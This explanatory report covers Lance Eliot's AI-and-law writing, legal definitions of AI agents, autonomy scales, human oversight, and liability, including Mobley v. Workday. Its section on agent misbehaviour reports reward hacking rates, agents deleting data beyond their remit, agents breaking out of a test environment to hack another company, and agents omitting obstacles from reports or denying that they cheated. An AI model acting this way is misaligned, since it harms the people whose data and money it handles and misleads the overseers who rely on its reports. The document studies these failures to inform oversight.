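# Lance Eliot on agentic AI and the risks of autonomous AI agents

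## Lance Eliot's work and what an AI agent is

Lance Eliot is a consultant and columnist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the law, including AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Generative AI, the better-known kind, produces text, images or code in answer to a prompt, and a person then acts on the result. Once software can spend money or delete files for its user, lawyers have to ask how much it should do alone, who should supervise it, and who pays for any damage.

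Details of Eliot's career come from author biographies, which authors usually supply themselves. The National Law Review describes him as an AI scientist and consultant who advises law firms through his company, Techbrium. It says he was previously a technology executive, venture capitalist, partner in a consulting firm and professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory. It also says his Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. In March 2023 LawNext, a directory of legal technology, gave the figure as 6.8 million and listed him as a current fellow of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, but the National Law Review describes him as a former fellow. New Law Journal mentions his book *AI And Legal Reasoning Essentials*.

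This account draws on an article by Eliot in the National Law Review, papers he posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2020, and his columns for the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. It uses only the list of titles and the free openings of two columns from the Daily Journal. Eliot's Forbes columns on agents were not available. The texts used here show what he thinks about AI and law in general. Applying them to agents is an inference, and the Forbes columns may say something different.

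The Daily Journal lists 71 columns by Eliot between July 2020 and December 2022. All but one appeared before December 2021, roughly one a week. Some of the titles are close to the subject of this report ("When AI is the criminal", "Legal personhood at the outskirts of spontaneous AI"), though none contains the word "agent". His main paper of 2020, *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, sets out seven levels of autonomy for software that reasons about law. He then applied the same scale to competition law in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (2020) and used it to speculate about the long-run future of the legal system in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020).

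### Law applied to AI, and AI applied to law

Eliot's National Law Review article, *The Expanding Domain of AI and the Law*, has no calendar date, only "Volume XIV, Number 315". If the number counts the days of 2024, the date is 10 November 2024. The article treats the American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI as recent, which fits that date.

Eliot splits the field into two parts. The law applied to AI covers the statutes, regulations and voluntary ethical codes that govern the technology. AI applied to the law covers the use of AI in legal work, such as managing cases, finding precedents, drafting documents and monitoring compliance with professional rules. He thinks each part helps with the other, because firms that use AI learn first-hand what the rules have to deal with, and firms that advise on the rules become more careful users. Eliot, whose own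 business includes advising law firms about AI, addresses the article to them throughout and presents new regulation as an opportunity for them to specialise.

The article concerns AI in general and never mentions agents. It comes closest when it lists "autonomous systems" among the kinds of AI that people forget when they think only of ChatGPT, and when it predicts lawsuits over responsibility across the AI supply chain. The omission stands out in hindsight because, if the November date is right, two leading AI companies had released tools for agents only weeks earlier. In October 2024 OpenAI released Swarm, an experimental framework for building systems of several cooperating agents, which Tom's Guide contrasted with the instant answers of a chatbot in *OpenAI reveals Swarm*. The same month Anthropic let Claude 3.5 read screenshots, move a cursor and click (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing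 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

An agent that buys plane tickets falls in the first half of Eliot's division because courts and lawmakers have to decide how to treat it. An agent that files court documents for a law firm falls in both halves, since the firm's professional duties apply alongside whatever rules govern the agent. Eliot's detailed work on autonomy belongs to the second half. His seven levels measure how well software performs legal reasoning, and he did not design them for agents that make purchases.

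### Too narrow or too wide

One warning in the article, about legal definitions of AI, applies directly to agents. If a definition is too narrow, Eliot writes, new rules can miss their targets; if it is too wide, they may "unintentionally restrict non-AI technologies". He gives no example and proposes no definition. In *Dissecting a legally opined definition of artificial intelligence* (2020), he had already told Daily Journal readers that defining AI is much harder than it looks, and that many court cases have depended on the meaning of one word. A handbook on legal definitions from Aspen Digital similarly states that no single definition of AI is correct, and that the choice of one affects how far a law reaches and how it is enforced.

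Three examples make a fair test of whether the warning applies to the word "agent": a thermostat, a chatbot that only answers questions, and a booking agent with access to a credit card. A usable definition should include the booking agent and exclude the thermostat, but people disagree about the chatbot.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, starting with the one in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. It defines an agent as anything that we can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". A thermostat qualifies, with its thermometer as a sensor and its switch as an effector. Such a broad definition suits a textbook that studies everything from heating controls to robots in one framework, but it would do harm in a statute, and at least one legislative document comes close to it. In its summary of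 the *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a US bill on consumer agents, Senator Warner's office describes an agent as something that perceives its environment, acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and makes decisions with minimal human oversight in service of a goal. A thermostat could fit this description too, because it reads the temperature and follows a preset rule to turn on the boiler without asking anyone.

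The bill itself, however, uses a narrower term than the summary. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the duties apply to a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, within a limited and revocable scope. This definition excludes thermostats, as well as booking agents when the site they deal with is too small to count as a large platform. That limit may be what the drafters want in a bill about competition, but it would be odd in a general law on agents.

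The first definition in California's Senate Bill 1106 had the opposite problem: it was too narrow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 1106* (2026), it covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning systems whose output depends partly on chance. A system also had to be able to break a goal into tasks, carry out actions such as purchases, and get outside its own network or its user's. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that a system could carry out tasks and use outside services by itself and still be excluded because it didn't leave the network in the required sense. For example, a booking agent with access to a customer's card might have been excluded if it ran entirely inside one travel company's systems.

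The committee adopted a replacement definition, under which agentic AI is a system that pursues multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing or delegating them, adjusts its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world, for example by making purchases. A separate clause excludes any system that only responds to direct prompts and has no network or shell access (a shell is the command line through which a program controls a computer). The definition therefore covers the booking agent but not the thermostat or the plain chatbot. A chatbot that can search the web has network access, so the exclusion does not cover it, and its status depends on whether a series of searches counts as pursuing a multistep goal. The phrase about consent leaves unclear whether an agent that asks before it pays qualifies. The sensible reading is that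 it does, since it adjusts its search without asking, but a company with money at stake could argue otherwise. The drafting was also unfinished, as the list of actions breaks off after "operating outside its own", with no noun following.

None of this became law. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's legislative tracking page *SB 1106* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of "agent" either.

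The California analysis also gives a reason to doubt that Eliot's two errors are equally bad. The committee prefers an umbrella term to start broad, because a later statute can easily narrow it, while a narrow term is hard to widen once other laws have borrowed it. California's general definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and had spread to 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months. The argument holds as long as later statutes actually narrow the term. If a legislature attached a duty directly to the wording in the Warner summary, makers of heating controls could reasonably object that it covered their products.

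In an earlier paper, from 2020, Eliot declined to tie his levels to any particular AI technique because techniques keep changing and a framework built around the current ones would become outdated. The committee likewise holds that statutes should define a system by what it does. The word "stochastic" breaks that rule because it describes how today's language models produce text.

Researchers have also tried to define agents by function, but the results are only partly useful to lawmakers. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for agency. A system must choose actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat because its designers fixed its response in advance and it has no model of outcomes to revise. But they treat agency as a matter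 of degree, and a language model on its own meets all three conditions to some degree, so their definition doesn't give a company a yes or no answer on whether a law covers its product. Another of the seven definitions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, from Shavit and colleagues, requires actions that keep contributing to a goal "over an extended period of time" without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand. This also excludes the thermostat, but it may exclude an agent that buys a flight in two minutes as well.

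Writers also disagree about what "agentic AI" means. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision, and uses "AI agent" for a single unit. Many other writers use the two terms interchangeably. The broader sense, AI built from one or more agents, is safer to use when discussing harm, because even a single agent with a credit card can do a lot of damage.

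### A flight under $600

*Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the change from chatbots to agents is structural, and criticizes legal definitions for treating autonomy as a quantity. A chatbot runs once and returns an answer, while an agent runs in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In an invented example of this loop, a user asks an agent to book a flight to New York next Friday for under $600.

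To search, the agent first turns the sentence into a query, with a departure airport, a date and a choice between one-way and return, and sends it to an airline or a booking service. It has to guess some details, such as whether the $600 includes a suitcase, because the user did not say. An executive of Travelport, which connects airlines to booking platforms, told Mills (2026) that a vague request still has to get the traveler to the right city on the right day. Mills's article, *Seeking Value*, ran in Newsweek and is tied to a sponsored video series.

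Next, the agent compares the offers. Suppose it overlooks a $45 baggage fee listed further down the page for a $580 flight. The trip would cost $625, but the agent chooses that flight as the cheapest.

Up to this point the mistake is only a wrong answer. A chatbot could have made it, and a user who noticed the fee would have lost a few minutes. The wrong answer becomes a wrong action when the agent pays, even though its reasoning is no worse than before. The airline issues a ticket, the card is charged $625, and undoing the purchase may cost a cancellation fee.

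Finally, the agent reports to the user. If it repeats the $580 figure, the user may not discover the error until the card statement arrives, and by then any free cancellation period may have passed.

An agent that logs into an account or passes on a passport number has already acted, even if it hasn't paid for anything. In other work, the dangerous step may be a single command. The California analysis describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The committee therefore considers not only whether outputs are accurate but also whether a system chooses suitable actions, uses its tools safely and respects legal and personal boundaries.

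The travel industry has begun to check agents' purchases at the moment of payment. On 12 November 2026 Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the safeguards. The user approved the specific booking and price beforehand, the agent never saw the card number, and a mismatch between the approval and the transaction would have stopped the payment. Any further purchase needed fresh approval. In the $600 example, the mismatch check would stop a charge of $625 against an approval of $580, but not a poor choice that the user approved because the agent had described it badly. Nor would it reveal a cheaper flight that the agent never found. The transaction was a demonstration, and the companies named neither the airline nor a launch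 date.

Companies disagree about whether to let AI agents make bookings. In September 2026, Booking.com launched Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). In November, United Airlines restricted agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal transport and aviation rules, according to Campbell in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (2026).

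## How much autonomy to give an agent, and who checks it

A travel company that lets an agent book flights has to decide which steps the agent may take alone and which a person must approve. Eliot's seven-level legal scale answers part of that question, though applying it to a booking agent is only an illustration.

### Seven levels, adapted from self-driving cars

Eliot adapted his scale from SAE J3016, the standard that engineers use for self-driving cars, because it was accepted worldwide. That standard runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). He started with the minimum of two levels and added another whenever he saw a difference worth marking. One addition, which the driving standard lacks, is a top level for AI that reasons better than people.

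| Level | Name | What is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | People do the legal reasoning, mostly on paper |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Everyday tools such as word processing and online legal documents |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, and machine learning that predicts how cases will end |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Software that does some legal reasoning but still assists a lawyer |
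| 4 | Domain autonomous | Software that reasons without human help, within one area of law |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same across all areas of law, at a human standard |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability |

The biggest change comes between Levels 3 and 4, where the software goes from assisting a lawyer to working without one. Level 5 broadens what it can do. Level 6 is a placeholder that Eliot says may never be filled.

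Eliot gives examples for the lower levels, 1, 2 and 3, but no measurable line between them. He relies on a "reasonableness test", which means judging whether a rating fits the spirit of the scale. He expects vendors to push for Level 2 when their product belongs at Level 1. He rules out fractional ratings such as 2.5 and suggests that a standards body might one day certify products. He also mentions a worry that a vendor who claims Level 4 could face legal trouble if the product doesn't deserve it.

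At Level 4 of the driving standard, a car counts as highly automated within stated conditions, such as certain roads or times of day. Eliot replaces those conditions with areas of law, such as bankruptcy or tax, but leaves open how large an area has to be. He concedes that someone could pick one so narrow that autonomy within it would be nearly trivial. On a similar scale for travel, an agent that books one airline's domestic flights and an agent that plans and pays for any trip in the world could both qualify as Level 4.

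A more serious problem for agents is that Eliot's adaptation of the standard leaves out who takes over when something goes wrong. The driving levels specify this. At Level 3 a person must respond if the car signals that it needs help, and at Level 4 nobody has to. Eliot's levels describe what the software can do, but not who approves its actions.

An older scale that Eliot quotes, by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000), does cover approval. At the fifth of its ten levels, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto. At the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the human, and at the tenth it ignores the human. Two equally skilled booking agents could be at the fifth and seventh levels, and only the one at the seventh could spend money without asking. This scale is the more useful of the two for deciding how to set up an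 agent.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents on a five-level scale by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when the program just prints an answer. At the second, the model picks between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to it. At the fourth, it decides which step to take next and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

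The two scales can therefore rank the same system very differently. A highly capable legal program that only printed its opinions would reach Eliot's Level 5 but stay at the lowest level of the other scale. An agent that wrote and ran its own scripts would reach the highest level of that scale even if it performed poorly.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the premise that each step up their scale moves control from people to software. That is true of control over what the program does next, but control also depends on what the agent can access. A coding agent that runs its scripts in a sealed test environment can do little harm outside it, while an agent with access to a bank account can empty it without writing any code, a danger the paper also raises. The paper defines full autonomy in two ways. Its table requires only that the model create and run new code, while its introduction adds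 that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". Many coding agents would meet only the first definition.

They then argue that risk to people rises with autonomy. To support this, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, security and safety grow at higher levels of autonomy, because people see and approve less of what the agent does. Errors also build up when each step depends on the one before. This reasoning is plausible, but they measured no actual harm, so the study can't show how steeply risk rises, or whether a reliable model with a lot of freedom is more dangerous than an unreliable one with little.

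The next premise, that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against the risk, has become hard to defend. In the paper's own analysis, agents become more helpful and efficient as they gain autonomy, at least when they are accurate. Agents also now finish long software jobs by writing and running code. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that these agents work within limits that somebody set, and so are not fully autonomous in the stricter sense. In that case their proposal would not restrict most coding agents. They do address the argument that highly general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

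Finally, the argument depends on human control being effective. The paper's example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control where the people in charge have independent information and a strong reason to use it, but a manager who approves a hundred agent requests in an afternoon may have neither.

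Even if all four premises hold, they support strict limits on what agents may access at least as well as they support a ban on development. The paper recommends clearer levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and tests that it stays within its limits, all of which fit the milder conclusion.

### Trust but verify

In his National Law Review article, Eliot accepts that AI may do a large share of some legal work, provided that people oversee it, and recommends a "trust-but-verify mantra". He wants human control above all in tasks that need in-depth legal judgment. He warns that lawyers who rely too much on AI can lose their clients' trust and get into trouble with judges. His example is the lawyers who believed whatever AI produced and cited cases it had invented. He doesn't name a particular incident, set a limit on autonomy, or say how much checking is enough.

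An invented court case is about the easiest AI error to catch, because a lawyer with the draft can look up the citation in a few minutes and normally has time to do so before filing. The lawyers in Eliot's example had that chance and didn't take it. They were the human oversight, so their failure is evidence against any plan that consists only of putting a person in charge.

If an agent files the document itself, there is no pause between drafting and filing, so a lawyer who verifies it afterwards will find the invented case already in front of the judge. Likewise, a later check will find that a payment has already been sent or a database already deleted. Eliot's "verify" rule can prevent harm from agents only if it also requires that someone check before the agent acts or that people can undo the action.

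The person checking an agent also sees less of the work. A lawyer reviewing a draft can read all of it, but someone supervising an agent through fifty steps will often read only the agent's summary.

### How often agents misbehave

Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task without doing what the task was for. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It lists how often agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and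 Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, on the same set of scenarios. Choosing a different model can therefore change the risk a great deal at the same level of autonomy, which a rule based only on levels wouldn't account for. Mitchell and colleagues could still reply that autonomy determines how much damage a cheating agent can do. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure hazards, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will misbehave in a particular office. But at a thousand such tasks a day, even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would mean about eight cheats a day.

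Some agents have done this outside a test. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, to find answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions the incident in its report on Gray Swan's results. OpenAI then built a test from the incident to see whether a model would exceed its authorised limits when given a hard or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI modelled the test on a failure it already knew about.

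Agents can also leave problems out of their reports on their own work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the new models, including the one with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A law firm might read that its agent had finished checking the citations in a brief, and not learn that the case database was offline.

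Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Outside reviewers, whether human or AI, can also be unreliable at detecting cheating, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. The study's solution is to plant known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This improves tests, but a supervisor can't rely on it in daily work, where nobody has planted the shortcuts.

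### More loops than people

There also have to be enough reviewers. The online betting company DraftKings already handles trillions of transactions, and agents that talk directly to other agents add to the volume. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," Zach Maybury, the company's chief technology officer, said at a Fortune conference in June 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*).

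Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs thirty seconds to review each one. Reviewing every action would take more than a thousand people working eight-hour days, and they still wouldn't notice much in thirty seconds.

One option is to require approval only for steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If one action in 200 needs approval, the company has 5,000 approvals a day, which about fifty people could handle at five minutes each. On Parasuraman's scale, a booking agent would search at the seventh level, where it acts first and reports afterwards, and pay at the fifth, where it acts only with approval.

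User reports give this approach some support. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and nearly four in five as negligible or minor. If those proportions are roughly right, most misbehaviour does little damage and reviewers can concentrate on a small part of it. But the proportions are uncertain, because nobody verified the complaints and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

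Selective approval has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide in advance which steps are dangerous, and a step that seems routine, such as deleting old files, can be dangerous if one of the files belongs to another team. The person approving a step also needs accurate information. An approval screen that repeats the agent's summary will leave out whatever the agent left out, so it should get details directly from the source, such as the price from the airline or the list of files from the storage system.

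Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero proposed a different limit at the same conference. She said a company can let an agent go quite far when a task has a clear right answer, because the results are easy to test, but that it becomes hard to remove the human when the decision involves judgement. This is close to Eliot's view, but it leaves out how serious a mistake would be. A bank transfer has one correct account number, yet money sent to the wrong one may be impossible to recover. Choosing the tone of an internal memo takes judgement but hardly needs a supervisor. A company would do better to consider both how hard a result is to check and how hard it is to reverse.

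Anthony Moisant, an executive at the job site Indeed, suggested constantly testing whether results match the intended ones. Testing suits a service with 645 million job seekers because it can reveal a fault that recurs across many cases. It is much less effective against a single disastrous action, which may happen between tests.

Other proposals give people a way to stop the agent. In Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, the author and company founder Faisal Hoque recommends a "kill switch" for each application, since no one could switch off all AI at once. The article also calls for outside auditors to track how companies build, test and run their agents. A kill switch can prevent the next bad action if somebody notices the first in time, but it can't undo what the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

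A simpler idea is to tell agents not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 cybersecurity tasks and three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when given the instructions. Some of the remaining cheating changed form, from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but someone still has to check the work.

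Companies with too few human reviewers may turn to AI reviewers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Among agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no earlier work on display, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that catches one agent cheating may therefore have to remove the bad work and restart the other agents that saw it.

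## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Eliot writes in his National Law Review article that companies are adopting AI quickly, often without legal advice, and he expects them to be slow to seek it. He expects consumers to sue both the developers of AI and the businesses that adopt it, and courts to face many cases about who in the supply chain is responsible, from makers and sellers to the firms that use AI. He proposes no rule for settling these disputes. Who is liable depends heavily on the kind of claim the injured person brings, and even a simple mistaken purchase can lead to several kinds.

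### The $1,800 ticket

Suppose a travel company, the deployer, offers its customers a booking agent that runs on an AI model from another company, the developer. A user asks for a flight under $600, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,800. The airline wants to keep the money, and the user wants at least the extra $1,200 back.

The airline will say it has a contract, and it has a good argument under US law. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the law firm Goodwin explains in *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2025). Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract with each other, and the law attributes their acts to whoever authorised them. A person who sets up an agent to make purchases would therefore generally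 have to honour them, though Goodwin warns that UETA's drafters had much simpler systems in mind.

In Goodwin's example, a user asks an assistant to replace a coffee maker and gets a $1,200 espresso machine. That user never set a budget, so the agent followed its instructions, if badly. The booking agent, by contrast, broke an explicit limit. The user can argue that the authorisation covered only tickets under $600, and the airline can reply that it saw a working card and had no way of knowing about the limit. Under agency law's doctrine of apparent authority, a principal who gives outsiders good reason to believe that a human agent has permission usually has to honour the deal. Giving an AI agent a working card looks a lot like giving outsiders such a reason, so the user will probably have to pay the airline and try to recover the money from someone else.

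A human travel agent who ignored the limit would owe the user compensation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the main summary of US agency law, requires agents to follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority. Instructions are often vague, and a human agent would have to interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which platform to use or what to sell. An instruction to stay under $600 needs no interpretation. But the Restatement also requires an agent to be a person, meaning an individual, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and obligations. Software doesn't qualify, so the user has no claim against the AI booking agent itself.

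The travel company can be an agent in law. If it undertook to book flights for customers, the user can argue that the company is the agent and the software is just how it does the job. The company would probably point to its terms of service, which may describe the software as a tool and limit what the company owes. But a company can't always avoid liability for its software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite a case in which Air Canada was liable after its customer service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. The case helps the user only by analogy, because Air Canada's software acted for the seller and the booking agent acts for the buyer.

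Liability gets more complicated if the booking agent passes the search to a second company's agent and the price limit is lost in the handoff. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If courts applied the same rule to the travel company, it couldn't avoid the user's claim by blaming the second company.

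To claim negligence, the user has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A travel company that let the model judge prices, with no fixed check before payment, would have trouble showing it took reasonable care, because ordinary software can easily compare $1,800 with $600. Goodwin recommends asking users to confirm purchases above a threshold and giving them a simple way to reverse an agent's actions. Confirmation would probably have prevented this loss, but a way to reverse actions would not have helped once the agent had bought a non-refundable ticket.

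The company might object that nobody could have foreseen this particular error. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The requirement would hardly matter in the ticket case, since anyone who gives software a credit card can foresee that it might overspend. It would matter more if, for example, the agent had cancelled the user's hotel to free up money for the flight.

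The developer is harder to hold liable. It would argue that the travel company chose to connect the model to a payment system, and the travel company would blame the model. Kolt proposes considering which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. These may be different companies. The travel company could have blocked the payment, but if it is a small start-up, only the developer may be able to compensate thousands of customers. Kolt does not say which criterion should take priority.

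Under product liability, the user might not have to prove carelessness. US law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe. Strict liability applies most clearly to manufacturing defects. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that the distinction fits AI poorly and argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like bad steel in a car. The user would still have to show that bad data led to the $1,800 purchase, and Kolt notes that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Many US courts also restrict negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, leaving those losses to contract law. The user's best claim is probably in contract against the travel company, so the outcome may depend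 on the terms of service.

### Mobley v. Workday

When Eliot wrote, a lawsuit was already under way against Workday, a company that supplies AI to other businesses. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle and screen applications. None of them hired him, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that those laws do not cover a software vendor.

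The laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She read the laws to mean that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

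Lin did not extend this to every software company. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, and neither would the company whose email service delivered the rejections. Those programs take no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, because they recommend some candidates and reject others.

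She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Because the employers did not intend to discriminate, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law did not cover the vendor. The example is a good argument against letting companies avoid responsibility by splitting a decision between them.

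The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, not its software, so it doesn't matter that software is not a legal person. The user with the $1,800 ticket could argue that the travel company took over choosing a flight, much as Workday allegedly took over choosing candidates. The card network that passed on the charge is more like the email service. But Lin was interpreting the wording of discrimination statutes, and a court hearing a dispute about a plane ticket would not have to follow her.

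At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. Such claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it, so they suit cases about software, where intent is hard to prove.

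In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a lenient standard and let Workday challenge the group once more evidence came in. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she held Workday's liability under that law to rest on its own conduct on employers' behalf, not on its customers' liability. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

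More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. If the court accepts that these differences matter, applicants may have to sue one by one, which few people can afford. A hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

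### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, can handle AI agents with limited changes. He objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary rules about cause and effect. He compares the problem to medical malpractice. When a patient dies after bad treatment, nobody can be sure that good treatment would have saved them, but courts have found ways to decide such cases. He sees more serious difficulties with highly complex systems, and with systems that mainly benefit people other than the company that would pay for the harm.

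The malpractice comparison is helpful but incomplete, because doctors can use the records of many similar patients to estimate how much a mistake mattered, while a person harmed by an agent may have only a receipt. With the right access, though, AI cases could be easier than medical ones. Kolt points out that developers can make agents keep detailed records of their actions, and that researchers can run experiments on agents that would be impossible with people. An expert could give the booking agent the same task a thousand times, with and without the suspected fault, and count how often it overspent. Whether Herbosch is right about causation may depend less on tort doctrine than on whether courts can get the logs and a working copy of the model.

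Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who don't, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that doctors are using it. The ticket buyer chose the agent and could have used a card with a low spending limit. Mobley couldn't choose which software employers used, so it would be unfair to expect him to protect himself that way.

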